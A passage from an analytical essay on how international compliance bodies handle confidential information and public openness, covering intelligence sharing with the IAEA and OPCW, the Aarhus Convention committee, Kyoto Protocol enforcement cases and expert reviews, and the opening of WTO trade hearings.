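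The confidential channel that Carnegie and Carson recommend reduces the expected loss from revealing a source while preserving much of the gain from exposing a violation. Suppose a government gains 5 from exposing a violation but loses 8 if its source is revealed. It will not publish the evidence. If it can instead tell an inspectorate that has a one in four chance of leaking, its expected loss is only 2, so sharing is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats a private tip as equal in value to a public one, which it may not be. Still, the example illustrates why imperfect security can be enough, and why governments would stop sharing if leaks became common.

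One of Carnegie and Carson's cases is the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Germany had released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who then returned to mass graves and destroyed the evidence. The United States supported the tribunal but withheld much of what it knew. The tribunal then allowed more closed hearings and let prosecutors use intelligence to find other evidence instead of presenting it in court. American officials shared more intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

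The sequence fits the theory, but it also has another explanation. Prosecutors indicted Milošević in May 1999, while NATO was bombing his country. By then the United States had much more to gain from incriminating him than a few years earlier, so it might have shared more information even under the old procedures.

In a broader test, Carnegie and Carson collected data on when states gave the IAEA intelligence and examined every known case of a country pursuing nuclear weapons. Their article *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports that stronger protection for intelligence at the agency led states to share more of it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. In the book, they also study trade and foreign investment, and estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential information.

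The rise in sharing is the more convincing of the two nuclear results because it follows directly from the theory, but other things changed while the agency was improving its security. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors, the agency began to rely much more on outside information (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2012). That discovery gave governments a reason to offer more intelligence and also gave the agency a reason to protect it better. The fall in suspected facilities is even harder to interpret, since it could mean that better detection deterred governments, that they hid their work more successfully, or that fewer of them wanted the bomb.

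The main objection, which Carnegie and Carson raise themselves, is that such a channel gives influence to the best-informed states. The United States leads in collecting intelligence, and Carnegie and Carson also name Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Britain, Germany, France and Israel. Such a state can report its rivals and stay silent about its friends. An inspectorate can check the tips it receives for accuracy, but it could still treat states unfairly because it never receives the tips that were withheld, even if all its findings are true.

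This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, but silence also has a price.

Without a confidential channel, the same powerful states would still hold the intelligence, and they could use it in private diplomacy or to justify acting alone, without an inspector checking it first. But the channel makes their influence less visible to other members, and a government accused based on secret evidence may never learn who supplied it.

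### Breaches, attempts and accusations

In a review of the convention's operation, OPCW (2023) counted 40 confidentiality incidents since the previous review in 2018. There were 17 in 2020, possibly because the pandemic had moved much work online, and seven in 2021. The organisation blamed almost all of them on member states that had sent confidential material in ways its policy forbids. The OPCW's controls on its own staff do not prevent such errors. By mid-2022, only 123 of the convention's 193 parties had told the secretariat how they handle the confidential information they receive.

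The best-known breach came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 an unpublished engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. An investigation ordered by the director-general concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had violated their confidentiality obligations. Their supporters regard them as whistleblowers who believed that the OPCW's published report on Douma was wrong. The organisation's policy treats any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, whatever the motive, so the finding does not settle who was right about Douma.

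Outsiders have also tried to break into the OPCW's network. On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their car contained equipment for intercepting wireless traffic. The Netherlands expelled the men and made the case public that October, while Russia denied the accusation. The Dutch government said it had stopped the operation before the men got into the network, and no data is known to have been lost. The OPCW keeps its more sensitive files on a separate network with no internet connection, and it reports that sophisticated attacks have continued.

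In December 2021 protesters forced their way into the building and slightly injured a guard. Assessing its own security, the OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the protesters had breached the secure area but said that confidential information from member states remained protected.

Restricted IAEA reports leak routinely, and journalists regularly quote those on Iran within hours of member states receiving them. Because so many governments hold copies, a leak alone is little evidence of misconduct by the agency's staff. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion, attributing the leak to officials of a country critical of Iran. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned that the agency's credibility would suffer if it did not vet and handle such outside material carefully.

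Iran made a much more serious accusation in June 2025, when its officials and state media said that the IAEA had passed confidential information to Israel. They cited documents that Iran's intelligence ministry claimed to have taken from Israel. Nobody has independently confirmed the charge in public. The agency maintains that it is impartial. Its director-general, Rafael Grossi, made his own complaint that week, saying the agency had established that some of its confidential documents had ended up in Iranian hands several years earlier.

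On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. A law suspending Iran's cooperation with the agency took effect in early July. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared that agreement void in November, and they still disagreed over access at the start of 2026. The bombing alone would have given Iran a reason to shut inspectors out, so it is hard to tell how much the alleged leak contributed.

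## Open hearings and published findings under the Aarhus Convention, from 2002

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public the right to obtain information, take part in decisions and go to court in environmental matters. A secretive committee would have been a poor fit for a treaty that makes governments disclose information, and article 15 requires any review of compliance to allow "appropriate public involvement".

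In November 2000, experts from nine governments and two environmental organisations met in London to draft options for the convention's compliance committee. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which provides the treaty's secretariat, published the options in its *Report on the Second Meeting of the Task Force on Compliance Mechanisms* (2000). One option would have obliged the committee to keep secret anything it received in confidence, as long as the sender gave a reason. Another would have limited secrecy to a short list of cases. The experts also left open whether the committee should close every meeting at which it examined a complaint from the public.

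At their first meeting, in Lucca, Italy, in October 2002, the parties chose the short list and dropped the compulsory closed meetings. Their decision, I/7, created a committee of eight members, later nine, who serve as individuals and do not represent governments. Environmental groups can nominate candidates.

### Openness as the default

UNECE's *Review of Compliance* (2004) gives the full text of paragraphs 26 to 31 of decision I/7, which deal with confidentiality. Under paragraph 26, the committee may keep information confidential only if one of the exceptions in the next three paragraphs applies.

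Paragraph 27 protects information only if someone supplied it in confidence and it belongs to a category that the convention already lets governments withhold from the public, such as internal government communications, national defence, public security, commercial secrets or intellectual property. A government cannot protect a document just by marking it confidential, though a state can do so at the OPCW.

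Under paragraph 28, any information that a party supplies in confidence when reporting its own failure to comply stays confidential, even if it fits none of those categories. Under paragraph 29, the committee must also keep confidential the information a person supplies, and everything about their identity, if they request this because they fear being penalised, persecuted or harassed.

Under paragraph 30, the committee closes a meeting only when necessary to protect information covered by these exceptions. It cannot close a hearing to let officials speak more freely, which was one of the ozone committee's reasons for turning away an environmental group in 1995.

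Paragraph 31 keeps protected information out of the committee's public reports and determines which governments may read it. Any party can ask for confidential information that bears on a recommendation, and must keep it confidential, much as under the ozone procedure. But no party may see information that a frightened complainant has asked the committee to protect, because even a friendly government might pass it on.

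### Known to the committee, hidden from the state

Paragraph 20 makes anonymous communications inadmissible, even though someone who fears reprisals might prefer not to give a name to anybody. Decision I/7 gives no reason. The most likely reason is that the committee has to judge whether a complaint is abusive, may need more evidence from the complainant, and must send the complainant its draft findings. It could do little of this with an unknown sender. So complainants identify themselves to the committee, which withholds their names from the state if they ask.

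The committee soon widened this protection, deciding that complainants could also ask for confidentiality if they feared for someone else, according to UNECE's *Report of the Compliance Committee* (2005).

Withholding a complainant's name may not conceal their identity, because the committee must bring each complaint it takes up to the government's attention, and the details can identify the sender. Paragraph 29 therefore extends confidentiality to the details, though the government then cannot answer them.

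Secrecy is also of little use to an organisation that campaigns in public. Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group with cases still before the committee. At their 2021 meeting, the other parties pressed Belarus to reinstate it. When Belarus refused, they adopted a decision on its non-compliance by a three-quarters majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Aarhus Convention and PRTR Protocol* (2021). This was the convention's first formal vote on a compliance decision, and Belarus left the following year.

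The same meeting created a rapid response system for threatened campaigners, run by a special rapporteur. Martins (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, reports that the rapporteur, Michel Forst, was dealing with more than 100 complaints by June 2026.

### From complaint to findings

The committee first met in March 2003 and worked out most of its practice within two years. It publishes each admissible complaint and the significant documents that follow on its website, leaving out only what it must keep confidential. The government has up to five months to reply. The committee then discusses the case in open session, where the government and the complainant can speak and observers can watch.

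The committee closes its meeting to the public when it starts drafting its findings. Decision I/7 bars the government and the complainant from taking part in preparing or adopting the findings, and the committee reads this as requiring a closed session. It sends the draft to both sides, takes account of their comments, and then adopts and publishes the final version. The meeting of the parties then decides whether to endorse the findings.

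In December 2004 the committee took up its first six cases, five from the public and one from Romania, which objected to a Ukrainian shipping canal through the Danube delta. It found breaches in all but one. No government had sent a proper reply by the deadline, and some had sent nothing. The committee regretted this because it saw the procedure as a dialogue. Publishing the complaints was evidently not enough to make governments answer on time, although the procedure was new to all of them.

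The public has brought nearly all the committee's cases since then. By 17 October 2024, the committee had received 210 communications from the public and three submissions from parties, according to Clément's *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*. Romania's complaint was one of the three, so at most two parties had reported their own failures in more than two decades.

The governments in Victor's ozone cases reported their own non-compliance much more readily than governments have under the Aarhus Convention. Private meetings may explain part of the difference, but the prospect of funding may too. The Aarhus procedure also lets a resident complain before the government has decided whether to report itself.

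The figure of 210 is a running total that includes closed cases, but Martins reports that the number now open is a record. Jonas Ebbesson, who chaired the committee for ten years, regrets in *Ten years a chair* (2025) that it has too many cases and too few resources to review them in good time. Delay does more harm under an open procedure, because an accusation can stay on the website for years before the committee decides whether it is true.

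The backlog may get worse. In June 2026 a group of campaign organisations warned governments that the committee would soon have only part of one staff member's time. Their letter, EEB's *Call for action to address critical funding needed* (2026), attributes the shortage to late and missing contributions. The committee held its February and June meetings that year online.

### When a state can claim secrecy

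The committee also rules on complaints from people whose governments have refused them information. These rulings concern national authorities, not the committee's own files. But paragraph 27 uses the same list of exceptions that applies to those authorities, so the rulings suggest how the committee would treat a government that wanted to keep evidence off the website. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the main rulings.

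The committee found that Slovakia had broken the convention by declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential, with no possibility of release. Slovak law also required officials to consider the public interest in withholding information. The committee pointed out that the convention instead requires them to consider the public interest in disclosing it.

Officials have to decide document by document what to keep confidential. Romania could withhold the minutes of particular meetings about nuclear sites, but not every study its officials had used to choose the sites. The committee also wanted Romanian law to define commercial secrets as clearly as possible, to leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions. In a Ukrainian case, it held that a government may black out protected passages in a document but must release the rest.

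The committee rejected the argument that a government may refuse to release information simply because a third party has not agreed. Dutch provincial officials who were defending developers' permits in court had agreed with the developers to keep their exchanges confidential, but the committee held that these exchanges were not internal documents. A developer also cannot use copyright to keep an entire environmental impact study from the public.

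The committee accepts some claims of confidentiality. Public bodies, and in exceptional cases a whole state, can have legitimate economic interests to protect. The United Kingdom was entitled to remove the locations of freshwater pearl mussels from a document, because publishing them might have endangered the animals' breeding sites. But a government must disclose information if doing so would serve a significant public interest and do relatively little harm.

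The committee has examined defence secrecy less. Schneider and Andrusevych list only one case under defence and public security, Slovakia's. It concerned a blanket rule, so the committee did not have to decide how much danger would justify withholding a particular military document. Martins, who writes for a network of environmental groups, says that officials routinely invoke security or competition when people ask about the environmental effects of arms production and data centres, but she gives no figures.

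### One missed target under both procedures

An invented case shows how the two procedures differ. The Aarhus Convention sets no pollution targets, so the case involves a new treaty that limits each country's emissions of an industrial solvent and could borrow either procedure. A country called Arland may emit 100 tonnes a year but emits 130. Its officials know that this happened because the country's only maker of surgical tubing tried a cleaner process, found that it ruined the product, and went back to the solvent. The firm has told the government that it emitted 45 tonnes, and has handed over test results from which a rival could learn how the cleaner process works.

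Under the ozone procedure, Arland reports its national total and the secretariat asks about the excess. Arland's officials then explain it at a closed meeting and give the committee the firm's file in confidence. The committee's members are ten governments, some of which may have their own tubing manufacturers. The public report that follows names Arland and gives its national total and the explanation that a manufacturer had technical trouble. It omits the firm's emissions and test results, which any other party can ask to read if it keeps them secret. People living near the factory learn about the case from the report.

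Under the Aarhus procedure, one of those residents can start the case. The committee publishes her complaint once it is admissible, so the public may read the accusation before Arland's answer. The committee posts Arland's reply online without the test results, which are commercial secrets. But it would probably have to publish the firm's figure of 45 tonnes, because the convention does not protect emissions data as commercial secrets when they matter for protecting the environment.

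At the hearing, the resident can tell the committee that a factory across the border has made the same process work. The committee closes the session only while it discusses the test results. Decision I/7 does not make clear whether she may stay for that part, because it entitles her to take part in the discussion but also requires everyone involved in the committee's work to protect confidential information. She and Arland then receive the draft findings.

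Arland could keep more information secret by reporting itself. It could then give the committee even the 45-tonne figure in confidence, since paragraph 28 does not limit the kinds of information a self-reporting party can protect.

| Audience | Ozone procedure | Aarhus procedure, after a resident's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | The whole file, for a closed meeting | The whole file, for a mostly open hearing |
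| Other governments | The report after the meeting; the firm's file on request, in confidence | The public file as the case proceeds; test results on request, in confidence, if they bear on a recommendation |
| The resident | The report after the meeting | Arland's public reply before the hearing; the draft findings before adoption |
| The public | The national total; the report after the meeting | The complaint, the public reply and the hearing as they happen; the final findings |

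Both procedures let rival governments, but not rival firms, read the test results. The main advantage of the Aarhus procedure is that an outsider can challenge Arland's excuse before the committee decides. The main drawback is that Arland stands publicly accused, perhaps wrongly, for months or years. Zambia, which had counted some of its refrigerants twice, might have been publicly accused even earlier under the Aarhus rules, though an outsider might also have spotted the mistake sooner.

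### Findings that governments would not endorse

The committee's findings do not bind a state directly. But as Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain, once the meeting of the parties endorses them, they show how the parties agree the treaty should be read. Endorsement therefore matters a great deal to a government that dislikes a finding. The parties normally decide by consensus, so a determined party can often delay a decision about itself.

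In 2017 the European Union objected to the endorsement of the committee's finding that EU law gave the public too little access to review of the EU's own decisions. According to Sharman, in *Environmental democracy under pressure*, the EU argued that endorsing the finding would upset the separation of powers between its executive and its courts. The parties postponed the decision. By 2021 the EU had amended its law, and the parties endorsed the finding and closed the case.

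At that 2021 meeting the EU asked for another postponement, this time on a finding about state aid, the government subsidies to companies that the European Commission has to approve. The committee wanted the public to be able to challenge approvals that broke environmental law. The parties agreed, as an exception, to wait until 2025. The EU said it had run short of time, but Sharman argues that this excuse hid disagreement among its governments over the remedy. The Commission revised its rules in May 2025.

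The same meeting had outvoted Belarus. The cases differed because Belarus had shut down a complainant and refused to change its position, while the EU promised to study its options. But the EU also had far more votes. It holds 27 of the 48 votes when every party attends, according to the European Commission, so the other parties cannot reach a three-quarters majority without it.

In November 2025 the dispute was mainly about the United Kingdom. The committee had found that the British government failed to consult the public properly on the bill that prepared the country's law for leaving the EU. The parties met in Geneva and postponed the decision on the United Kingdom, but accounts differ on how they came to do so.

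The Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's member governments, reports in *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) that the committee adopted its finding on the United Kingdom only in October. The EU and its members proposed postponing recent findings to an extraordinary meeting in 2026, because there were too many of them and they were too complex to assess properly in the time available. The parties agreed to postpone only the decision on the United Kingdom and to discuss the compliance procedure before their next regular meeting.

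Barritt and Leino-Sandberg describe an attempt to weaken the committee, in which the United Kingdom, with the EU's support, tried to postpone all the findings until 2029. The committee had followed the same timetable as for the six previous meetings, so postponement would have changed the rules after the committee had complied with them. Áine Ryall, the committee's chair, and Eleanor Sharpston, a member, made this point to the parties, and the EU then changed its position. The United Kingdom did not, and said that endorsing the findings would amount to "constitutional upheaval".

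The Council of the European Union's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States*, which EU officials drafted before the meeting, helps to reconcile the two accounts. It proposed deferring findings that the parties had received less than nine or twelve months earlier, which would have affected decisions on eight countries, six of them EU members. One passage suggests an extraordinary meeting in about two years, but the statement prepared for Geneva refers to the next meeting of the parties. So the EU's proposal was based on timing, as the Council says, but it could also have delayed the decisions until 2029.

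The complaint about time has some merit, because a month is not long for 27 governments to agree on a response. Decision I/7 also requires the committee to finish its report twelve weeks before the parties meet, and October was later than that. Sharpston told the parties that no document was late, which could be true if the deadline applies only to the committee's general report. But the EU weakened its case by proposing major changes to a different decision at midnight before the meeting opened, three weeks after the deadline for amendments.

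Lack of time cannot explain the whole British position. On the morning of the meeting, the government also refused to endorse findings about the high cost of going to court, according to Barritt and Day in *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice*. The barristers' chambers No5 (2026) points out that part of that dispute goes back to complaints made in 2013, and that the parties had already recorded the problem in 2017 and 2021.

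The parties also argued over who could sit on the committee. The Commission had nominated a member of its own Legal Service. Ryall, Norway and Switzerland objected that the committee had always avoided serving officials, and Barritt and Leino-Sandberg report that Ryall was prepared to resign. The Commission accepted a compromise candidate. The written rules did not settle the question. The experts' draft of 2000 had included an optional ban on members of the executive branch, but the parties left it out in 2002, so the committee's independence from governments rests partly on custom.

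### The review of 2026 and the source of the resistance

According to Schneider and Andrusevych, in July 2026 the British finding was still the only one that the parties had not endorsed. The review had barely begun, with a working group of the parties discussing a plan for a survey in June and further discussions at later meetings. According to its statements in the Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026), the EU wanted the survey to cover how and when governments can comment on draft decisions, and what role the EU's highest court should have in interpreting the convention. It also supported a British suggestion that the parties might revise decision I/7, but added that this did not prejudge the outcome.

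Open hearings probably did not provoke the resistance. If they had, the EU and the United Kingdom would likely have tried to close them or restrict the online files. The EU asked for neither in its June statements, and in one of them it praised the committee's transparency.

Letting the public file complaints may have mattered more than holding open hearings. Members of the public bring nearly all the cases, and they have no reason to avoid complaining about a government's courts or subsidies. By contrast, the governments on the ozone committee never put unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund on their agenda.

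Martins believes that governments unhappy with the findings are also withholding money. The campaign groups' letter lists 28 parties, more than half, that had not yet paid for 2026. But seven of them, including the EU, Georgia and Luxembourg, are also on the letter's list of the best contributors for 2025. Some governments may be punishing the committee, but a late payment from a usually reliable contributor is weak evidence of that.

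The content of the findings explains the resistance better. At the 2021 meeting the EU refused to endorse the finding on state aid but accepted three others that also called for it to act. The same committee reached all four through the same open procedure, so neither openness nor independence can explain the difference. Timing might explain it, if the state aid finding really came too late for the EU to prepare. But the EU's objection in 2017 was explicitly about its courts, and the British objection in 2025 was about how the government prepares legislation.

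The committee probably produced findings of this kind partly because its members were independent, since government representatives could have bargained over them before publication. The Commission's nomination is the only direct sign that a party wanted a less independent committee. The Commission denied that the nomination would have had this effect, arguing that it is the independent guardian of EU law and should not be compared to a national government.

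## Public hearings and confidential emissions data under the Kyoto Protocol, from 2005

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrialised countries. A country likely to exceed its limit could buy spare allowances from another, so a government that undercounted its emissions could in effect sell allowances it needed itself. The compliance committee, which the parties set up in Montreal in December 2005, could suspend a country from this market without first asking the meeting of the parties, whereas the ozone and Aarhus committees can only recommend a penalty.

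### Two branches and a defendant's rights

*Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2005), the committee's founding text, divides the committee into two branches of ten members each, all serving as individuals. The UNFCCC is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the protocol's parent treaty. The facilitative branch gives advice, helps governments find money and technology, and warns them early if they seem likely to miss their emissions limits.

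The enforcement branch decides whether an industrialised country has exceeded its emissions limit, broken the reporting rules or failed to meet the conditions for trading. If a country fails to meet the trading conditions, the branch must suspend it from trading. If a country exceeds its limit, the branch deducts 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne and bars it from selling allowances.

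A government facing losses like these is more like a defendant than an applicant for help, and the parties gave it a defendant's protections. Members of the enforcement branch must have legal experience. The party concerned can reply in writing, demand a hearing and bring its own experts. The branch then adopts a preliminary finding with reasons, which the party can answer before the final decision. A finding against a country needs three-quarters of the votes cast, including majorities of both the members from industrialised countries and those from developing countries, so neither group can punish the other on its own.

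A country that loses a case about its emissions limit can appeal to the meeting of the parties, but only on the ground that the branch treated it unfairly. Countries cannot appeal a suspension for poor reporting, so the earlier safeguards matter more in those cases.

### What outsiders may see

Under the 2005 procedures, a hearing "shall be held in public" unless the branch decides, on its own initiative or at the party's request, to hold some or all of it in private. UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022), which consolidates rules dating from 2006, extends this openness to all the committee's meetings and allows one to be closed only for "overriding reasons", which it does not define. Despite its strict wording, the Kyoto test leaves the choice to the branch, whereas the Aarhus committee has to match each closure to a listed exception.

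Only members, their alternates and secretariat staff may be present while a branch drafts and adopts a decision. The secretariat publishes the committee's documents, though the branch can withhold information supplied by the party concerned until its decision is final. This delay could help a government that does not want to argue its case publicly, but it would not help a company whose manufacturing process is still secret when the case ends.

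The 2005 procedures also make publication subject to "any rules relating to confidentiality", and the parties asked the committee to develop such rules where needed. The 2022 text still has no chapter on confidentiality, but it includes an oath in which members promise not to disclose confidential information, even after they leave. The missing chapter probably mattered little, because expert reviewers dealt with company data before a case reached the committee.

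Intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations may send "relevant factual and technical information" to a branch of the compliance committee once it has decided to take up a case, but they cannot start one. A case begins with a report from an expert review team, a party's report about itself or a complaint from another party. No organisation sent anything in the committee's first two enforcement cases, against Greece and Canada. Both concerned the administration of emissions accounts, so campaigners may have found them dull or had nothing to add to the experts' reports.

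### Greece, from review to suspension

Every industrialised country had to maintain a national system of offices, staff and procedures to measure its emissions. The reviewers examined Greece's system in the first half of 2007, while the environment ministry was taking over the technical work from a contractor. They could not establish who was responsible for what, or whether the contractor had passed on its knowledge, and they had no chance to meet the new staff.

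The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) reproduces the branch's decisions and lists the case documents available on its website.

| Date | Step | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2007 | The secretariat receives the review report | The report, but not the reviewers' discussions with Greek officials |
| 22 January 2008 | The branch votes electronically to take up the case | The decision and each member's vote |
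| 8 February | The branch chooses four experts to advise it | Their names and the questions for them |
| 26 February | Greece replies in writing | The reply |
| 4–5 March | The branch hears Greece and the experts | A webcast of the public parts of the meeting |
| 6 March | The branch adopts its preliminary finding | The finding and its reasons, but not the drafting |
| 17 April | The branch adopts its final decision | The decision, its reasons and each member's vote, but not the drafting |

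At the hearing, Greece described real progress. But by then it had handed some of the work to another contractor, and this change raised the same doubts. The branch found Greece in breach and wanted reviewers to visit the country and examine an inventory (the yearly account of a country's emissions) produced by the new system. Greece answered with further evidence in April. The branch replied that one inventory submitted on time did not prove that the system could survive a change of staff, and suspended Greece from the market.

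The vote was eight to one, and the decision names René Lefeber as the dissenter but does not give his reasons. That October the branch agreed that members who voted against a decision could publish an explanation. The ozone committee's reports, by contrast, attribute most questions to an unnamed member. Members of the Kyoto branch gave up that anonymity for their votes but kept it for what they said while drafting.

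Greece's first corrective plan was inadequate, and the branch sent it back in October. The branch restored Greece's trading rights on 13 November, after Greece submitted a revised plan, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*. Greece strengthened its system within seven months of a public finding, but it had also lost access to the market for that period, so it is unclear from this case whether the publicity or the loss of access prompted the change.

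### Canada and Croatia contest the record

Canada's case was about its registry, the electronic system in which a country records its allowances. The registry did not exist when the expert reviewers visited, and it was still unconnected to the international system when they published their report in April 2008. Canada blamed the delay on its purchasing procedures, which it had started only in July 2007. Two days before the hearing on 14 June, the secretariat published an independent assessment that found the registry good enough. The branch dropped the case the day after the hearing, but stated in its reasons that Canada had been in breach when the reviewers' report came out.

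Although Canada had won, in July it asked the branch to delete the statement, arguing that the branch had authority to decide only whether a country was currently in breach, not whether it had been in the past. The branch's chair had the secretariat reply that the case was over, but that Canada could ask to have its objection attached to the committee's annual report. Canada did so. The statement stayed in the decision, and the annual report includes five pages on why Canada thought it improper.

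No penalty depended on that sentence, so Canada's effort suggests that governments care about published reasons for their own sake. The chair's solution was good because it lets a government that dislikes a finding add to the public record without removing anything from it.

Before independence, Croatia had taken electricity from power stations elsewhere in Yugoslavia, which made its own 1990 emissions look low. In 2006 the parties to the parent climate convention let it add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 figure. Croatia used the higher figure to calculate its Kyoto allowance, arguing that the concession also applied under the protocol. The enforcement branch disagreed in November 2009 and suspended Croatia.

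Croatia appealed to the meeting of the parties, although appeals were meant for countries that had exceeded their allowance and Croatia's case was about how to calculate its allowance. The branch was still dealing with the matter in the year to October 2011, according to IISD (2011), and Croatia withdrew its appeal during that year. Croatia did not win its argument by making it in public, but other governments could see that it had openly relied on a disputed reading of the rules and had not hidden any emissions.

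### Twelve cases, the last one mostly closed

UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists twelve enforcement cases against eleven countries, with Ukraine appearing twice. In the last case, the enforcement branch confirmed in February 2025 that Liechtenstein had not met its commitment for the protocol's second period, which ended in 2020. To make up for this, Liechtenstein had to retire about 1.56 million allowances so that nobody could use them again.

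The branch heard Liechtenstein's representatives in closed session that June, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025). In September it did so again, and also discussed its own future workload in private. These were the only substantive items, so the public parts of both meetings were little more than formalities. UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025) for September records that Liechtenstein had retired the allowances the day before and that the branch ended the case.

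Neither report gives an overriding reason for the closed sessions. There may have been one, such as the security of the registry, but outsiders cannot check. Requiring the branch to publish its reason for closing a meeting would have taken little effort and would have let outsiders judge whether that reason met the test in the rules.

The protocol has no third period of emissions limits, so the branch expects no further cases. It recommended that the parties consider the committee's future, including whether to abolish it. In November 2025 the parties put the question off for a year.

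### How reviewers saw company data

A country's inventory adds up emissions from many sources, including individual factories. The reporting rules let governments combine categories to protect commercial and military information, much as the ozone secretariat publishes totals for groups of chemicals.

Expert review teams had to check how a government had calculated its emissions, which they could not do from combined figures alone. Under review guidelines that the parties adopted in 2005, a team could ask for the underlying data. A government that considered the data confidential had to explain why, citing any domestic law that protected it. Once the team had promised to keep the data secret, the government was supposed to provide enough to check the estimate, as far as its own law allowed.

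The reviewers signed agreements covering confidential information, and their duty of secrecy continued after they left the team. No reviewer could be a national of the country under review. Far fewer people could therefore see the information than under the ozone treaty. But governments nominated the reviewers, many of whom compiled inventories for their own countries, so a firm had to trust an official from a rival's country to keep a personal promise.

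If a government still withheld the data, the team described the problem and gave the government a chance to fix it. If that failed, the team could replace the government's figure with its own estimate, called an adjustment. It based the estimate on information such as published production statistics and standard emission rates, and then made it conservative, which meant erring against the country. For a year in which the limit applied, the team multiplied its estimate by a number greater than one, using a larger number when the estimate was more uncertain.

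Suppose a government reports that its only aluminium smelter emitted 80,000 tonnes but will not show reviewers the records. The reviewers estimate 100,000 tonnes and multiply by 1.12. The country must then cover 112,000 tonnes with allowances, whatever the smelter actually emitted. These figures are invented, and the table compares three possible levels of actual emissions.

| True emissions (tonnes) | Counted if reviewers see the records | Counted if they do not | Effect of secrecy on the country |
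|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 112,000 | Costs 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 112,000 | Costs 12,000 |
| 130,000 | 130,000 | 112,000 | Saves 18,000 |

The aim was to ensure that a country gained nothing by hiding its data. This works in the first two rows but fails in the third, where a factory emits much more than reviewers can estimate from outside and its government still does better by withholding the data. A larger multiplier would remove that advantage in more cases, but it would also penalize honest governments more heavily when their laws forbid disclosure.

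For the base year, usually 1990, the reviewers had to err on the low side instead. Most limits were a percentage of base-year emissions, so a country would gain from a figure that was too high. A multiplier of 0.89 would turn the same estimate of 100,000 tonnes into 89,000.

If adjustments raised a country's total for one year by more than 7 per cent, the country failed to meet the reporting rules and risked suspension from trading. A government could later have its own figure restored if it supplied a better-supported estimate in time and the reviewers accepted it.

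An adjustment resembles the adverse inference that trade panels can draw when a government withholds evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to decide that the government is hiding something. The ozone committee did something similar but milder with Somalia, leaving the old figure in place until documents arrived. Kyoto's rule suits data that outsiders can estimate reasonably well, but it would be much harder to apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a laboratory exists.

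A government that rejected an adjustment could take the dispute to the enforcement branch. Since 2013 the rules have entitled it to a hearing on request and to a decision within 11 weeks of being told that the branch has the case. The hearing is public by default. The government can end the dispute at any point by accepting the reviewers' number.

### Judgments made before the hearing

Review teams had a great deal of power through both the adjustment procedure and their role in starting cases. By October 2008 the committee had received initial review reports on 36 of the 39 industrialised parties. Two of these reports, on Greece and Canada, raised a question for the enforcement branch. For the other 34 parties, the reviewers' judgment was in practice final, and no public hearing followed.

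Reviewers did much of their work in private. At the end of a review week, a team gave the government a list of possible problems, known as a "Saturday paper", and the government had several weeks to respond. If it corrected its figures, the problem might never become a case. Outsiders could read the final report but could not watch the team decide whether the government's response was good enough.

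Review teams might also have treated similar countries differently. The enforcement branch asked the experts in the Greek case whether all teams used the same methods, then took the issue to the full committee, which warned in its 2008 report that inconsistent reviews and a shortage of experts could seriously compromise its work. In both cases, two of the four experts who advised the branch had also served on the review team whose report it was examining. They knew the facts best, but they had an obvious interest in defending their report.

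Defenders of the system can answer that the reviewers did not have the final say in disputed cases. The branch dropped the Canadian case after new evidence, and it could refuse an adjustment. The review reports were public and went to the committee even when they raised no question, and any party that thought a review team had been too lenient could bring its own complaint. Quiet correction can also spare a government a mistaken public finding like the one against Zambia under the ozone treaty.

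This answer is convincing for governments that think a team was too harsh, because they could get a hearing. It is weaker when a team was too lenient, because the government under review would not complain, governments rarely accuse each other, and members of the public had no right to start a case. The most useful remedy would have been to publish the Saturday papers and the replies after each review, with company data removed. Outsiders could then have compared how teams treated similar problems without having access to the reviews while they were under way.

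### After Kyoto

Later committees have not copied Kyoto's public hearings. The Paris Agreement's committee consults governments instead of trying cases against them. Four governments took part in its first direct consultations in 2025, according to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). The committee's annual report listed the difficulties that governments had described without saying which government had which. C2ES, an American climate policy group, counted about 59 cases still pending before the committee in August 2026. The 2023 high seas treaty calls for a transparent and non-adversarial committee, but the treaty's parties have yet to decide how much of the committee's work the public may watch.

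## Opening trade dispute hearings at the World Trade Organization, from 2005

Three months before governments set up the Kyoto committee, the World Trade Organization (WTO) held its first public hearing in a trade dispute. The WTO has no compliance committee for these disputes. A government that thinks another has broken the trade rules files a complaint, and the two must first try to settle it in private talks. If the talks fail, a panel of trade experts hears both sides and publishes a report. Until 2019, either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. A government that loses and does not comply may face tariffs on its exports, so the process resembles a lawsuit much more than the ozone procedure does.

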